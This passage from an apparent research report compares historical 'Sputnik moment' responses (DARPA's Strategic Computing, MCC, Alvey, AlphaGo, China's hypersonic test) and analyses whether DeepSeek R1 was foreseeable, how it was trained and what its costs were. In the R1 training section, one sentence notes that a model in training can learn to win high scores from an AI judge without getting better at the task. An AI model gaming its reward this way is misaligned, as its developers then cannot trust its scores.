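Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had his own reasons for wanting the money. He thought budget cuts in the 1970s had left university researchers short of money, and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He suggested a new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plan. In his written proposal of September 1982, Kahn asked for roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years. He justified the sum by saying that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United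 States on general AI technology.

Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path, but they used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He said he had made the trip to collect material for the argument. Feigenbaum, whose research DARPA had long funded, gave the same warning to a House committee. Other computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but Battista advised Congress to give Cooper substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

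DARPA gave the armed services a different reason. The executive summary of its plan, *Strategic Computing* (October 1983), does not mention Japan. It promises a self-driving vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots and a system to help command an aircraft carrier's battle group, at a cost of about $600 million over the first five years. President Ronald Reagan signed the first appropriation that December.

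Some experts doubted the plan from the start. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, sat on a Pentagon panel that reviewed the plan. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

He was partly right. According to Roland and Shiman, the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it promised. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, worked for particular tasks but could not be made general. But speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and the navy used two of the programme's planning systems. In 1990 the army used DARPA software to plan the move of a whole corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf, which cut such work from days or weeks to hours. The programme also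 helped to show that computers with thousands of processors could do useful work. By the early 1990s its managers had largely given up on machine intelligence in favour of computing speed.

### MCC and Alvey

American companies had organised their own response before DARPA's money arrived. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which competing firms would share research on chips, software and computer design. It opened in 1983 with nineteen member companies and spent $300 million over the next eight years.

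MCC disappointed its members. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) put its budget at about $55 million a year and reported that some members were worried by its difficulty in producing technology they could sell. MCC planned projects to last six to ten years, but the companies wanted quicker returns, so it took on shorter ones. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* describes its fall to "an inglorious near demise" in little more than a decade. MCC shut down in 2000.

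The research consortium MCC had two effects that outlasted it. The first was on joint research, which companies had feared would break competition law. Congress reduced that risk in 1984, and more than 173 research consortia had registered by 1991. The second was on Austin, Texas, although MCC was not founded to develop the city. Austin had beaten dozens of other cities to become MCC's home, and the IC² Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas, credits this with starting the city's technology boom. The university gained from MCC's arrival, so it has reason to view MCC favourably.

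Britain's answer was the Alvey programme, named after the chairman of the committee that proposed it. The government announced it in Parliament on 28 April 1983 (Hansard, 1983). Companies, universities and government laboratories would work together on software, chips, AI and how people interact with computers. The research would cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government would pay around £200 million. The committee had wanted the government to cover 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers limited the government's share to half so that companies would have a stake in the results.

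Ministers presented Alvey as historic, but the government's share of the funding came out of existing budgets. Opposition peers complained that the government had taken eight months to reply to the committee. When one asked what Japan was spending, Lord Trefgarne, for the government, said he had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report. By June 1984 officials had given technical approval to 47 projects, which accounted for £60 million of the public money, according to Hansard (1984).

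Alvey had more effect on how British researchers worked than on the industry's fortunes. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European companies and universities previously had very little contact, even within one country. Government delegations came home from Tokyo believing that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computers. Alvey and ESPRIT, a similar European Community programme, followed, and joint research became the normal way to spend public money on computing. Treleaven worked at a university that took part in such projects, so he was not a neutral judge. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

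### How far Japan fell short

Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a *New York Times* article from June 1992, when the project was ending. The project had cost the Japanese government $400 million and missed many of its goals. Japan's computer companies did not want the technology, and the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, said his critics now held it against him that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals."

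The project produced working parallel computers and trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that specialised reasoning machines had no market. The planners' choice was reasonable in 1982, but they kept to it while the industry developed in a different direction.

Kahn had warned that Japan would outspend the United States five to one, but Strategic Computing cost about two and a half times as much as the Fifth Generation project, not counting MCC or DARPA's existing spending on computers. Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. That growth is weak evidence that the response was needed, because Cooper and Kahn already thought Japan was on the wrong path before the response began.

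Whether Strategic Computing was an overreaction depends on whose decision is being judged. It was not one for DARPA's leaders, who wanted the programme even though they did not believe in the threat. Many members of Congress did believe in the threat. Some would probably have voted for the money anyway, since Reagan was increasing defence spending and DARPA had a good reputation, but it is hard to see why Battista would have urged Cooper to take more than he had asked for without that belief. The sponsors of the 1958 education act had similarly used a foreign threat to pass something they had wanted for years.

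### Tianhe-1A and Obama's speech

In October 2010 China's National University of Defense Technology announced that its Tianhe-1A computer had performed 2.57 quadrillion calculations per second on a standard test. The previous record, set by the American machine Jaguar, was 1.76 quadrillion. Tianhe-1A ran mainly on American chips, more than 14,000 processors from Intel and 7,000 from Nvidia, connected by a fast Chinese-designed network. China had therefore shown that it could pay for a very large computer and solve the difficult problem of making the parts work together, but not that it could make the chips.

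In his State of the Union address on 25 January 2011, President Barack Obama noted that China now had the world's fastest computer and largest private solar research facility. "This is our generation's Sputnik moment," he said, and called for more spending on biomedical research, information technology and especially clean energy.

Very little came of it. In the same speech Obama proposed a five-year freeze on annual domestic spending, and Republicans who wanted deeper cuts had just taken control of the House. That August he signed a law capping the budgets that fund most federal research, and inflation-adjusted research spending fell over the next two years. The United States regained the record without needing a new programme. A Japanese computer overtook Tianhe-1A in June 2011, and an American one, Sequoia, took first place a year later. The government had ordered Sequoia from IBM in early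 2009, before Tianhe-1A existed.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In the next case, China felt left behind. AlphaGo was a program that played the board game Go, made by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. Go was invented in China, and many experts had expected that computers would need another decade to beat the best players. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, by three games to none.

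China's State Council, its cabinet, approved a national AI plan on 8 July 2017 and published it twelve days later. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment and compared the plan to Kennedy's speech proposing a Moon landing. He wrote that more than 280 million people in China had watched AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

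Work on the plan began before Ke Jie's defeat in Wuzhen. The science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters in March 2017, two months before the match, that a plan was in preparation. The plan was approved only six weeks after the defeat, too little time to draft a national strategy and get it through the Chinese bureaucracy.

The 2016 match is a better candidate, since it came sixteen months before the plan. But the government's interest in AI predated that match too. In July 2015 the State Council had made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" programme for bringing the internet into other industries, and a three-year plan for AI followed in May 2016, only two months after Lee Sedol lost. Chinese officials also had other foreign examples to consider, including the AI strategy the White House published in October 2016.

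AlphaGo may still have made the 2017 plan more ambitious, or persuaded senior leaders to back it. That would fit Lee's account of public excitement, which he was well placed to see. But he also ran a venture capital firm that invested in Chinese AI companies, so he stood to gain from a story of national awakening. The dates suggest that AlphaGo helped a policy that officials were already preparing.

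### The hypersonic test of 2021

On 16 October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had secretly tested a new weapon that summer, a hypersonic glide vehicle, which can manoeuvre and flies at more than five times the speed of sound. A rocket had carried the vehicle part of the way round the world in low orbit, and it had then come down about two dozen miles from its target. China's foreign ministry said that the country had tested a reusable spacecraft.

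General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, said later that month that he did not know if this was quite a Sputnik moment, but that it was "very close to that". Part of the worry was that a weapon that goes into orbit can arrive from the south, while American radars and interceptors mostly face north, toward the shortest route for a missile from Asia.

The test changed less than this suggests. The United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, intended to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea, and China could already have overwhelmed them with ordinary missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed a nuclear weapon that used the orbital route from 1969 to 1983, and China added the glide vehicle. The test is better evidence that China wanted to be sure of getting past future American defences than that it had gained a new power to destroy American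 cities.

The Pentagon requested $3.8 billion for hypersonic research for 2022, a figure it had settled before the test, and $4.7 billion for 2023. The substantial increase was for existing programmes. Congress created no agency and passed no law comparable to those of 1958.

### Why some alarms led to action

The size of the response had little to do with how much the rival had demonstrated. The largest reaction was to a Japanese plan, while China's flight of a real weapon led only to a budget increase.

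The availability of money and prior preparation fits the cases better as an explanation. Kahn and Norris each had a proposal they could put a price on, and DARPA's came when Congress was already voting for larger defence budgets. Chinese ministries had been working on AI policy before AlphaGo played in Wuzhen. Obama also had proposals, but he faced a House that wanted to cut spending. In 2021 the US armed services already had hypersonic programmes, so they could respond to the alarm without new institutions.

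This explanation is easy to apply after the fact. Somebody in Washington has a plan ready for almost anything, so a researcher can always find one behind a measure that passed. A proper test would also look for ready plans that failed despite an alarm. The cases differ in other ways too. For example, Japan was taking customers from American companies, which gave business a reason to act that it did not have in 2021.

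A more basic problem with the list is that, as Lehman notes, analysts have no agreed threshold for calling an event "Sputnik-like". His own candidates range from the attacks of 11 September 2001 to the disappearance of a Malaysian airliner. He also thinks such an event needs a competitor willing to exploit it for political and military gain. By that standard the Fifth Generation project would not qualify, since Japan was an American ally and had invited Britain to take part.

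Lists of Sputnik moments rarely include events that caused no alarm. In 2010 a Japanese probe brought back samples from an asteroid after a seven-year journey. India later put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars, and China landed a rover on the Moon. Lehman observes that none of these affected the public as Sputnik had. Other achievements, such as the Chinese-made chip in Huawei's 2023 phone, worried officials but did not become famous as Sputnik moments.

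Leaving out surprises that drew little response makes mobilisation look more common than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that there had been 20 technological surprises since 1957 and that 4 had led to large programmes. If people remembered those 4 but only 4 of the other 16, half of the surprises they remembered would have led to large programmes, when the true share was one in five.

People who want action also use the label before anyone knows what will follow, as Obama and Milley both did. ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (June 2025) asked seven contributors which Chinese technology was most likely to cause the next one. Many such cases come to nothing, so they bias the sample in the opposite direction. A fairer sample would start with a list of foreign technical achievements that experts had thought unlikely, chosen without regard to how anyone reacted.

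## Could DeepSeek R1 have been foreseen?

Anyone who followed Chinese AI closely in late 2024 had good reason to expect a model like R1 within months. DeepSeek had been publishing its methods since January 2024, and in November it let the public try an early version of R1. But for most of 2023 and 2024, prominent people in both the United States and China estimated that China was about two years behind the United States, and many still assumed this when R1 came out.

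### Estimates of China's lag

In March 2023, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, admitted that the country would have to wait for comparable results, according to *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower* (The Nation, 2023). That June, Toner, Xiao and Ding reported in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that Chinese AI researchers they had spoken to thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. The article concluded that China trailed by "years, not months".

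They gave several reasons. Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted research from abroad, which made it hard to take the lead. They also depended on foreign chips. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Censorship forced developers to keep their models off many political subjects, and the crude methods they used made the models less useful in general. Recent Chinese products had also disappointed. When the search company Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, it showed only prerecorded examples.

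The article was meant to persuade Congress that it could regulate AI without handing the lead to China, and it cited the missile gap as a case of Americans overestimating a rival. Ding similarly told a Senate committee in September 2023 that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to put AI to use, as Delaney reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The missile gap is a good reason to check such estimates, but it is not evidence that the current one is too high.

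Business leaders gave similar figures well into 2024. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, said in October 2023 that China was "a couple years behind" because it lacked training data in Chinese and had lost access to the best chips. He still predicted that China would win in the end, according to the Harvard Gazette (2023). Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind". Le (2024), in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*, quotes him as saying that the chip controls had hurt Alibaba's own cloud business. In May Schmidt put the American lead at two to three years and again gave chips as part of the reason, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*.

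By September 2024 the investor Kai-Fu Lee estimated a much smaller gap, with the best Chinese models six to nine months behind and the weaker ones about 15 months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*. In October he told TMTPost (2024) that his own company, 01.AI, was only five months behind, because its new model had overtaken one that OpenAI released in May.

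The last column of this table works out which American models China could have matched if each estimate was right.

| Date | Whose estimate | Gap | American models that China could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Chinese AI researchers | at least 2–3 years | those of mid-2021 or earlier |
| October 2023 | Schmidt | "a couple years" | late 2021 |
| April 2024 | Tsai | possibly 2 years | spring 2022 |
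| May 2024 | Schmidt | 2–3 years | spring 2021 to spring 2022 |
| September 2024 | Lee | 6–9 months | December 2023 to March 2024 |
| October 2024 | Lee, on 01.AI only | 5 months | May 2024 |

If Tsai was right, the best Chinese models in April 2024 were no better than American models from before ChatGPT. But in January, DeepSeek had claimed that its model rivaled the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

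The research group Epoch AI has since measured the gap with an index that combines many tests. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14. So Lee was about right, and the estimates of two years or more were already too long when people made them. Test results may somewhat overstate Chinese models' abilities, because developers can train a model to do well on known tests, but the error would have to be very large for the real gap to be two years.

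The longer estimates are much closer to the gap in compute. Using data up to 7 January 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest Chinese language models had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 elsewhere. At that rate, China needed about two years to reach the level already reached elsewhere, so its largest models were using roughly an eighth as much compute (2.9 × 2.9 is about 8.4). Developers elsewhere had passed China's level only about 16 months earlier, because their compute was growing faster. That 16-month gap is still more than twice the average gap in test results.

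People who judged Chinese models by China's access to chips were therefore roughly right about the chips, but they wrongly assumed that matching an existing model takes as much compute as developing it in the first place. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates a discussion of this among Chinese researchers and investors at a private meeting on 26 January 2025. Participants thought that a follower needed only about a tenth of the compute, because pioneers have to train many models to find out what works.

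### DeepSeek before R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015 and that traded using machine learning. In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new AI organisation DeepSeek and announced that it was aiming for human-level AI, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), a Chinese interview with Liang. The company took no outside investment. It began with a stockpile of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. The number it had by the end of 2024 is disputed. The American analyst Dylan Patel guessed more than 50,000 newer chips, while participants in the January meeting believed it had the original 10,000 and perhaps 3,000 others.

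The first sign to get official attention came from another company, Huawei. In August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. The chip belonged to the 7-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean finer circuits), which was generations ahead of where the United States had hoped to stop China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Raimondo Says Huawei's Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024). The phone surprised the chip industry and the US government. But in April 2024 Raimondo told CBS that it proved "the export controls are working", because the chip was years behind American ones, as reported in BusinessWorld's *US commerce secretary downplays chip in advanced Huawei phone*.

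Raimondo was comparing the chip with the best American designs, but it was more advanced than Washington had meant to allow, so the controls had failed. The phone was still only an indirect sign of what was coming in AI, because DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's chips and did not need Huawei's.

In January 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, favourably reviewed DeepSeek's first paper on a large language model in issue 356 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He reported that DeepSeek's larger model beat Meta's Llama 2 on most of the English tests and all the Chinese ones, but came a distant second to OpenAI's GPT-4 on several others. He took the paper as evidence that many teams around the world could now build a serious language model from start to finish.

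### V2 and the price war

DeepSeek released its V2 model on 6 May 2024. V2 had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It could do this because it was a mixture of experts, a model that has many separate blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. V2 had more than 160 blocks and normally sent each token to six.

DeepSeek had also reduced the memory the model needed to process text. A language model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and uses them to generate the next one, so a long text takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek compressed these numbers, which cut the memory needed to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. Because it needed less memory and had fewer active parameters, V2 was very cheap to run. DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's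 GPT-4 Turbo.

Specialists noticed within a day. On 7 May, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, calculated that a server with eight chips could earn DeepSeek up to about $50 an hour and cost about $15 an hour to run, so the low price was probably not a subsidy. They also calculated that V2 had taken a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute while "not being so far off in performance". They concluded that Chinese companies were now competitive. On 13 May, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 372* that V2 came from a team with a deep understanding of how to train ambitious models, despite the export controls. He expected Chinese AI models to become as familiar as Chinese electric cars and drones.

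On the same day, *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) quoted Lee as saying that Americans had had theirs 17 months before. Lee apparently meant a product that would catch the public's attention, so he and Clark may both have been right.

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors also noticed, and they cut their prices. The start-up Zhipu cut the price of a basic model within five days. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then matched DeepSeek's price for its best model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said in an interview that July that the price war had taken him by surprise. He estimated that weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute Chinese developers needed to match the world's best, and that their models' learning less from the same data doubled it again, to four times as much. He said DeepSeek was working to close both gaps, and that money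 had never been a problem but the bans on advanced chips were.

### The last three months

By the end of 2024, English readers could find all of this in *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's annotated translation of the July interview. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". ArnoldIT expressed doubt in the title of its blog post about the translation, *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024).

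By then DeepSeek had given the clearest sign that R1 was coming. On 20 November 2024 it released R1-Lite-Preview, a reasoning model, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek reported that its model was better than o1-preview at mathematics, about as good at programming and worse at other tasks. Anyone could try it for free, and the company promised to publish the weights of a later version.

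Schmidt had changed his mind two days earlier. On 18 November he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind China. He said that he and others had expected to hold China back by restricting its hardware, "and it worked for a while" (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). In an undated interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he admitted that he had been wrong to put China two to two and a half years behind, and named Alibaba's Qwen among the models that had persuaded him. But he was now overestimating China. By Epoch AI's measure, American companies had made every leading model since 2023.

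V3 followed on 26 December, with a technical report that gave a strikingly low training cost. The technology writer Kevin Xu read the report and discussed DeepSeek in his newsletter just after New Year, nearly three weeks before R1's release. He recalled this in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, a later podcast.

Even a good forecast would have put the release slightly too late. If Lee's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag had applied to o1-preview, a Chinese equivalent would have appeared between mid-March and mid-June 2025, but DeepSeek released its preview in November 2024 and R1 in January. According to The Standard, Lee later cut his estimate to about three months in some core technologies and thought China was ahead in some others. After 20 November, it was public knowledge that DeepSeek had a reasoning model and meant to release a better one, though the release date was still unknown.

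### Why the signs did not spread

In 1957 the CIA's forecasts of a Soviet satellite were secret, so most legislators and voters could not learn from them. In 2024 the evidence about DeepSeek was free online, much of it in English, but few people outside the field read it.

The papers were hard to read, because much of what made V2 impressive was in the details of how it used memory and how its engineers had programmed Nvidia's chips. Clark, Patel and Nishball explained the significance in plainer language, but mainly for people already interested in AI. There seems to be no good count of how many officials or investors read the papers or these explanations. The fall in technology shares a month after V3's report suggests that few investors had read them.

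DeepSeek was also obscure. Schneider and colleagues write that even China's AI community rarely mentioned it before December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a price war that drew in the country's largest technology companies, but people who had heard of DeepSeek may have thought of it mainly as a cheap supplier, since its nickname in China was the "Pinduoduo of AI", after a discount shopping app. It had few reasons to advertise because it had no outside investors and little interest in consumer products. A Fortune (2025) profile of Liang on 29 January described him as relatively unknown until the week before.

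Many people who might have looked more closely at Chinese AI assumed it was well behind. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* recalls a general belief that American companies were two to three years ahead, and says that many had dismissed China's chances because of the chip controls. The controls did matter, as Liang said, but they took time to work. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from a British defence think tank, points out that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips, which it had obtained before the United States restricted them in October 2023. DeepSeek could keep using those chips after the rules changed. Someone could therefore have been right that the controls would eventually slow China down and still have underestimated what Chinese companies could do in 2024.

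The belief that Chinese companies only copied had a similar effect. American Affairs calls it a persistent myth that Americans held "against available evidence", but there was some evidence for it. 01.AI had built its system on Meta's Llama, according to Turing Post, and Liang's interviewer assumed that most Chinese companies did the same. The belief was a fair description of the typical Chinese developer. But the gap between two countries depends on their best developers, and Patel and Nishball had written in May that DeepSeek "did not copy what Western firms did".

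### What each group got wrong

People could have misjudged how good Chinese models were, or how much money and compute such models took. But the most common failure was probably that they weren't paying attention.

Specialists who followed DeepSeek misjudged its capability by a few months at most, and they had known since V2 that its models were unusually cheap. The public reaction did surprise some of them. The newsletter AI News (2025) wrote that it had never expected to see DeepSeek in the mainstream news. Well-informed people who did not follow the company, such as Schmidt before November, misjudged its capability by much more.

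Officials are harder to judge, because their public statements were mostly about chips. Their most likely error was also about capability, and came from treating the chip controls as a limit on what Chinese companies could build. Raimondo's reaction to the Huawei phone fits this, since she took the phone as proof that the policy was working even though it was an unwelcome surprise. But she was defending her own department's rules in a television interview and may have been less confident in private. Classified assessments may also have been better than officials' public statements.

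Investors had the most to gain from reading V3's report and had a month to do it, so their first failure was not paying attention. RUSI's commentary argues that share prices had also reflected an expectation that competitive models would need more compute than DeepSeek used, and that Chinese competition would be weaker.

Most of the public had never estimated how far China lagged in AI, so they could not have misjudged it. Many people probably first heard of DeepSeek when its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store chart.

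## What did R1 prove about capability and cost, and did investors read it correctly?

R1 showed that a Chinese company could roughly match OpenAI's best available reasoning model within months, and outsiders could check this because DeepSeek published the weights. It proved less about cost. The figure that alarmed investors, about $6 million, was a fair estimate for one training run, but many people mistook it for DeepSeek's total spending. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, yet Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled over the following year.

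### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 trained only to continue text. Like V2, it is a mixture of experts, and it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

DeepSeek then trained this model on problems whose answers a computer could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), released in January and published in revised form in *Nature* in September, explains the procedure. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer or, for code, passed a set of tests. It also rewarded attempts that put the reasoning and answer in the required format. Training then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts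 more likely and the worse ones less likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, with 32 problems in each.

The size of each adjustment depended on how an attempt compared with the other 15:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare success therefore has a strong effect. But if all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

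This method, called group relative policy optimisation, was cheap because it didn't need a second model to predict rewards. Developers often train such a model, about as large as the first, but DeepSeek only compared attempts with each other. DeepSeek also didn't use another AI model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to get high scores from such a judge without getting better at the task.

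The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Nobody had shown it how to reason at length, but its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work. Late in training it started writing "wait" much more often before reconsidering a step. Its reasoning was hard to read, though, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

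To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it had the resulting model answer problems and kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

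These later stages mostly made the model easier to use. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero, but on a test of following instructions it scored 83.3 per cent, up from R1-Zero's 46.6. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 did slightly worse than R1-Zero.

Other researchers soon got the basic method to work. On 25 January 2025, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported training a model of only 7 billion parameters in a similar way, using just 8,000 mathematics problems. Its AIME score doubled, from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), which describes this result, also notes that some researchers had tried similar methods two years earlier with much worse results, probably because their base models were weaker. That fits the arithmetic above,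 since this kind of reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

### R1's scores beside o1's

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. These are the ten tests for which it had scores for both models. The scores are percentages, except on Codeforces, where they are ratings like those used in chess.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
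| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | general academic knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | reasoning about a passage of text | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | little-known facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
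| Aider-Polyglot | editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |

R1 and o1 each lead on five benchmarks. R1's leads are all small, and o1 is well ahead on questions about little-known facts and on editing code. Epoch AI (2025) gave o1 six wins out of eleven because it counted Codeforces twice, once for each way DeepSeek reports it. It judged the models about equal for most purposes but thought o1 was probably a little better overall, since developers tend to publish results that favor their own models.

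DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it could not easily use the model from mainland China. It removed test questions from R1's training data, but admitted that its filter would miss reworded questions. Better evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking adjusted for style.

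R1 was therefore close to the frontier, but so were other models. In December Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a cheaper reasoning model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat R1 on the three tests that Google published. It got almost none of the attention that R1 did. OpenAI had also shown results from o3, a considerably stronger model that the public could not yet use.

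Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek could produce R1 quickly because reasoning models were new. Developers had only just begun training models to reason, so a small amount of compute still brought large gains. Patel and colleagues expected rivals to take longer to catch up once the leaders had spent more on this training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), calling the moment a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models. He considered V3 more impressive than R1 as engineering, and judged its performance close to that of American models seven to ten months older.

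### What the $5.576 million covered

DeepSeek gave the cost of training V3 in chip-hours, meaning one chip working for one hour. The main training took 2,664,000 hours, teaching the model to handle long texts took 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 chip would cost $2 an hour to rent:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek did not pay this bill, since it mostly ran its own data centres. The dollar figure depends on the assumed rent, and at $3 an hour it would be about $8.4 million.

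DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of turning V3 into R1 in January 2025, but did so that September, with the *Nature* version of the paper. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, R1 took another 41,000, and preparing the training examples took 5,000. At the same rental rate of $2 an hour, those 147,000 hours cost $294,000, which brings the total including V3 to about $5.87 million.

Outsiders could check part of this. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so Epoch AI multiplied 6 by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens to get about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, the chips could have done more than four times as many in the time DeepSeek reported, so they ran at about 23 per cent of their maximum speed, which is plausible for a model of this type. Epoch AI saw no sign that DeepSeek was underreporting and thought the cost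 was, if anything, rather high. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters from the published weights, but the number of tokens is known only from DeepSeek's own report.

Epoch AI also guessed in January that R1's extra training had cost about $1 million, roughly three times what DeepSeek later reported. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek was keeping quiet about this stage to avoid revealing how many chips it had. If the later figures are right, DeepSeek had little to hide, because this stage used only 512 chips at a time.

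V3 really was cheap to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was about as good or slightly worse, took 30.84 million GPU hours on better Nvidia chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3 took. Much of the difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about 11 times as many as V3 uses.

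Chip-hours are a safer comparison than dollars, which can make the gap look larger. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that Llama's training cost $170 million, 30 times DeepSeek's figure for V3. But that estimate works out to about $5.50 an hour for 30.84 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour.

Amodei argued that V3 was no cheaper than people should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. By late 2024, a model as capable as his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost a third or a quarter as much to train, and V3, which he considered weaker, about an eighth as much. He said Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, a smaller saving than his estimate implied.

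His argument is reasonable, but it depends on numbers that only he could supply. He would not give Sonnet's exact cost, and the fourfold rate was his guess, well above the 1.68-fold rate that his former team had published in 2020 for better algorithms alone. He also competed with DeepSeek and was writing to defend the American chip controls. Still, Patel and colleagues cited the same rate, and he and they both considered steep falls in cost normal. The new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the latest one.

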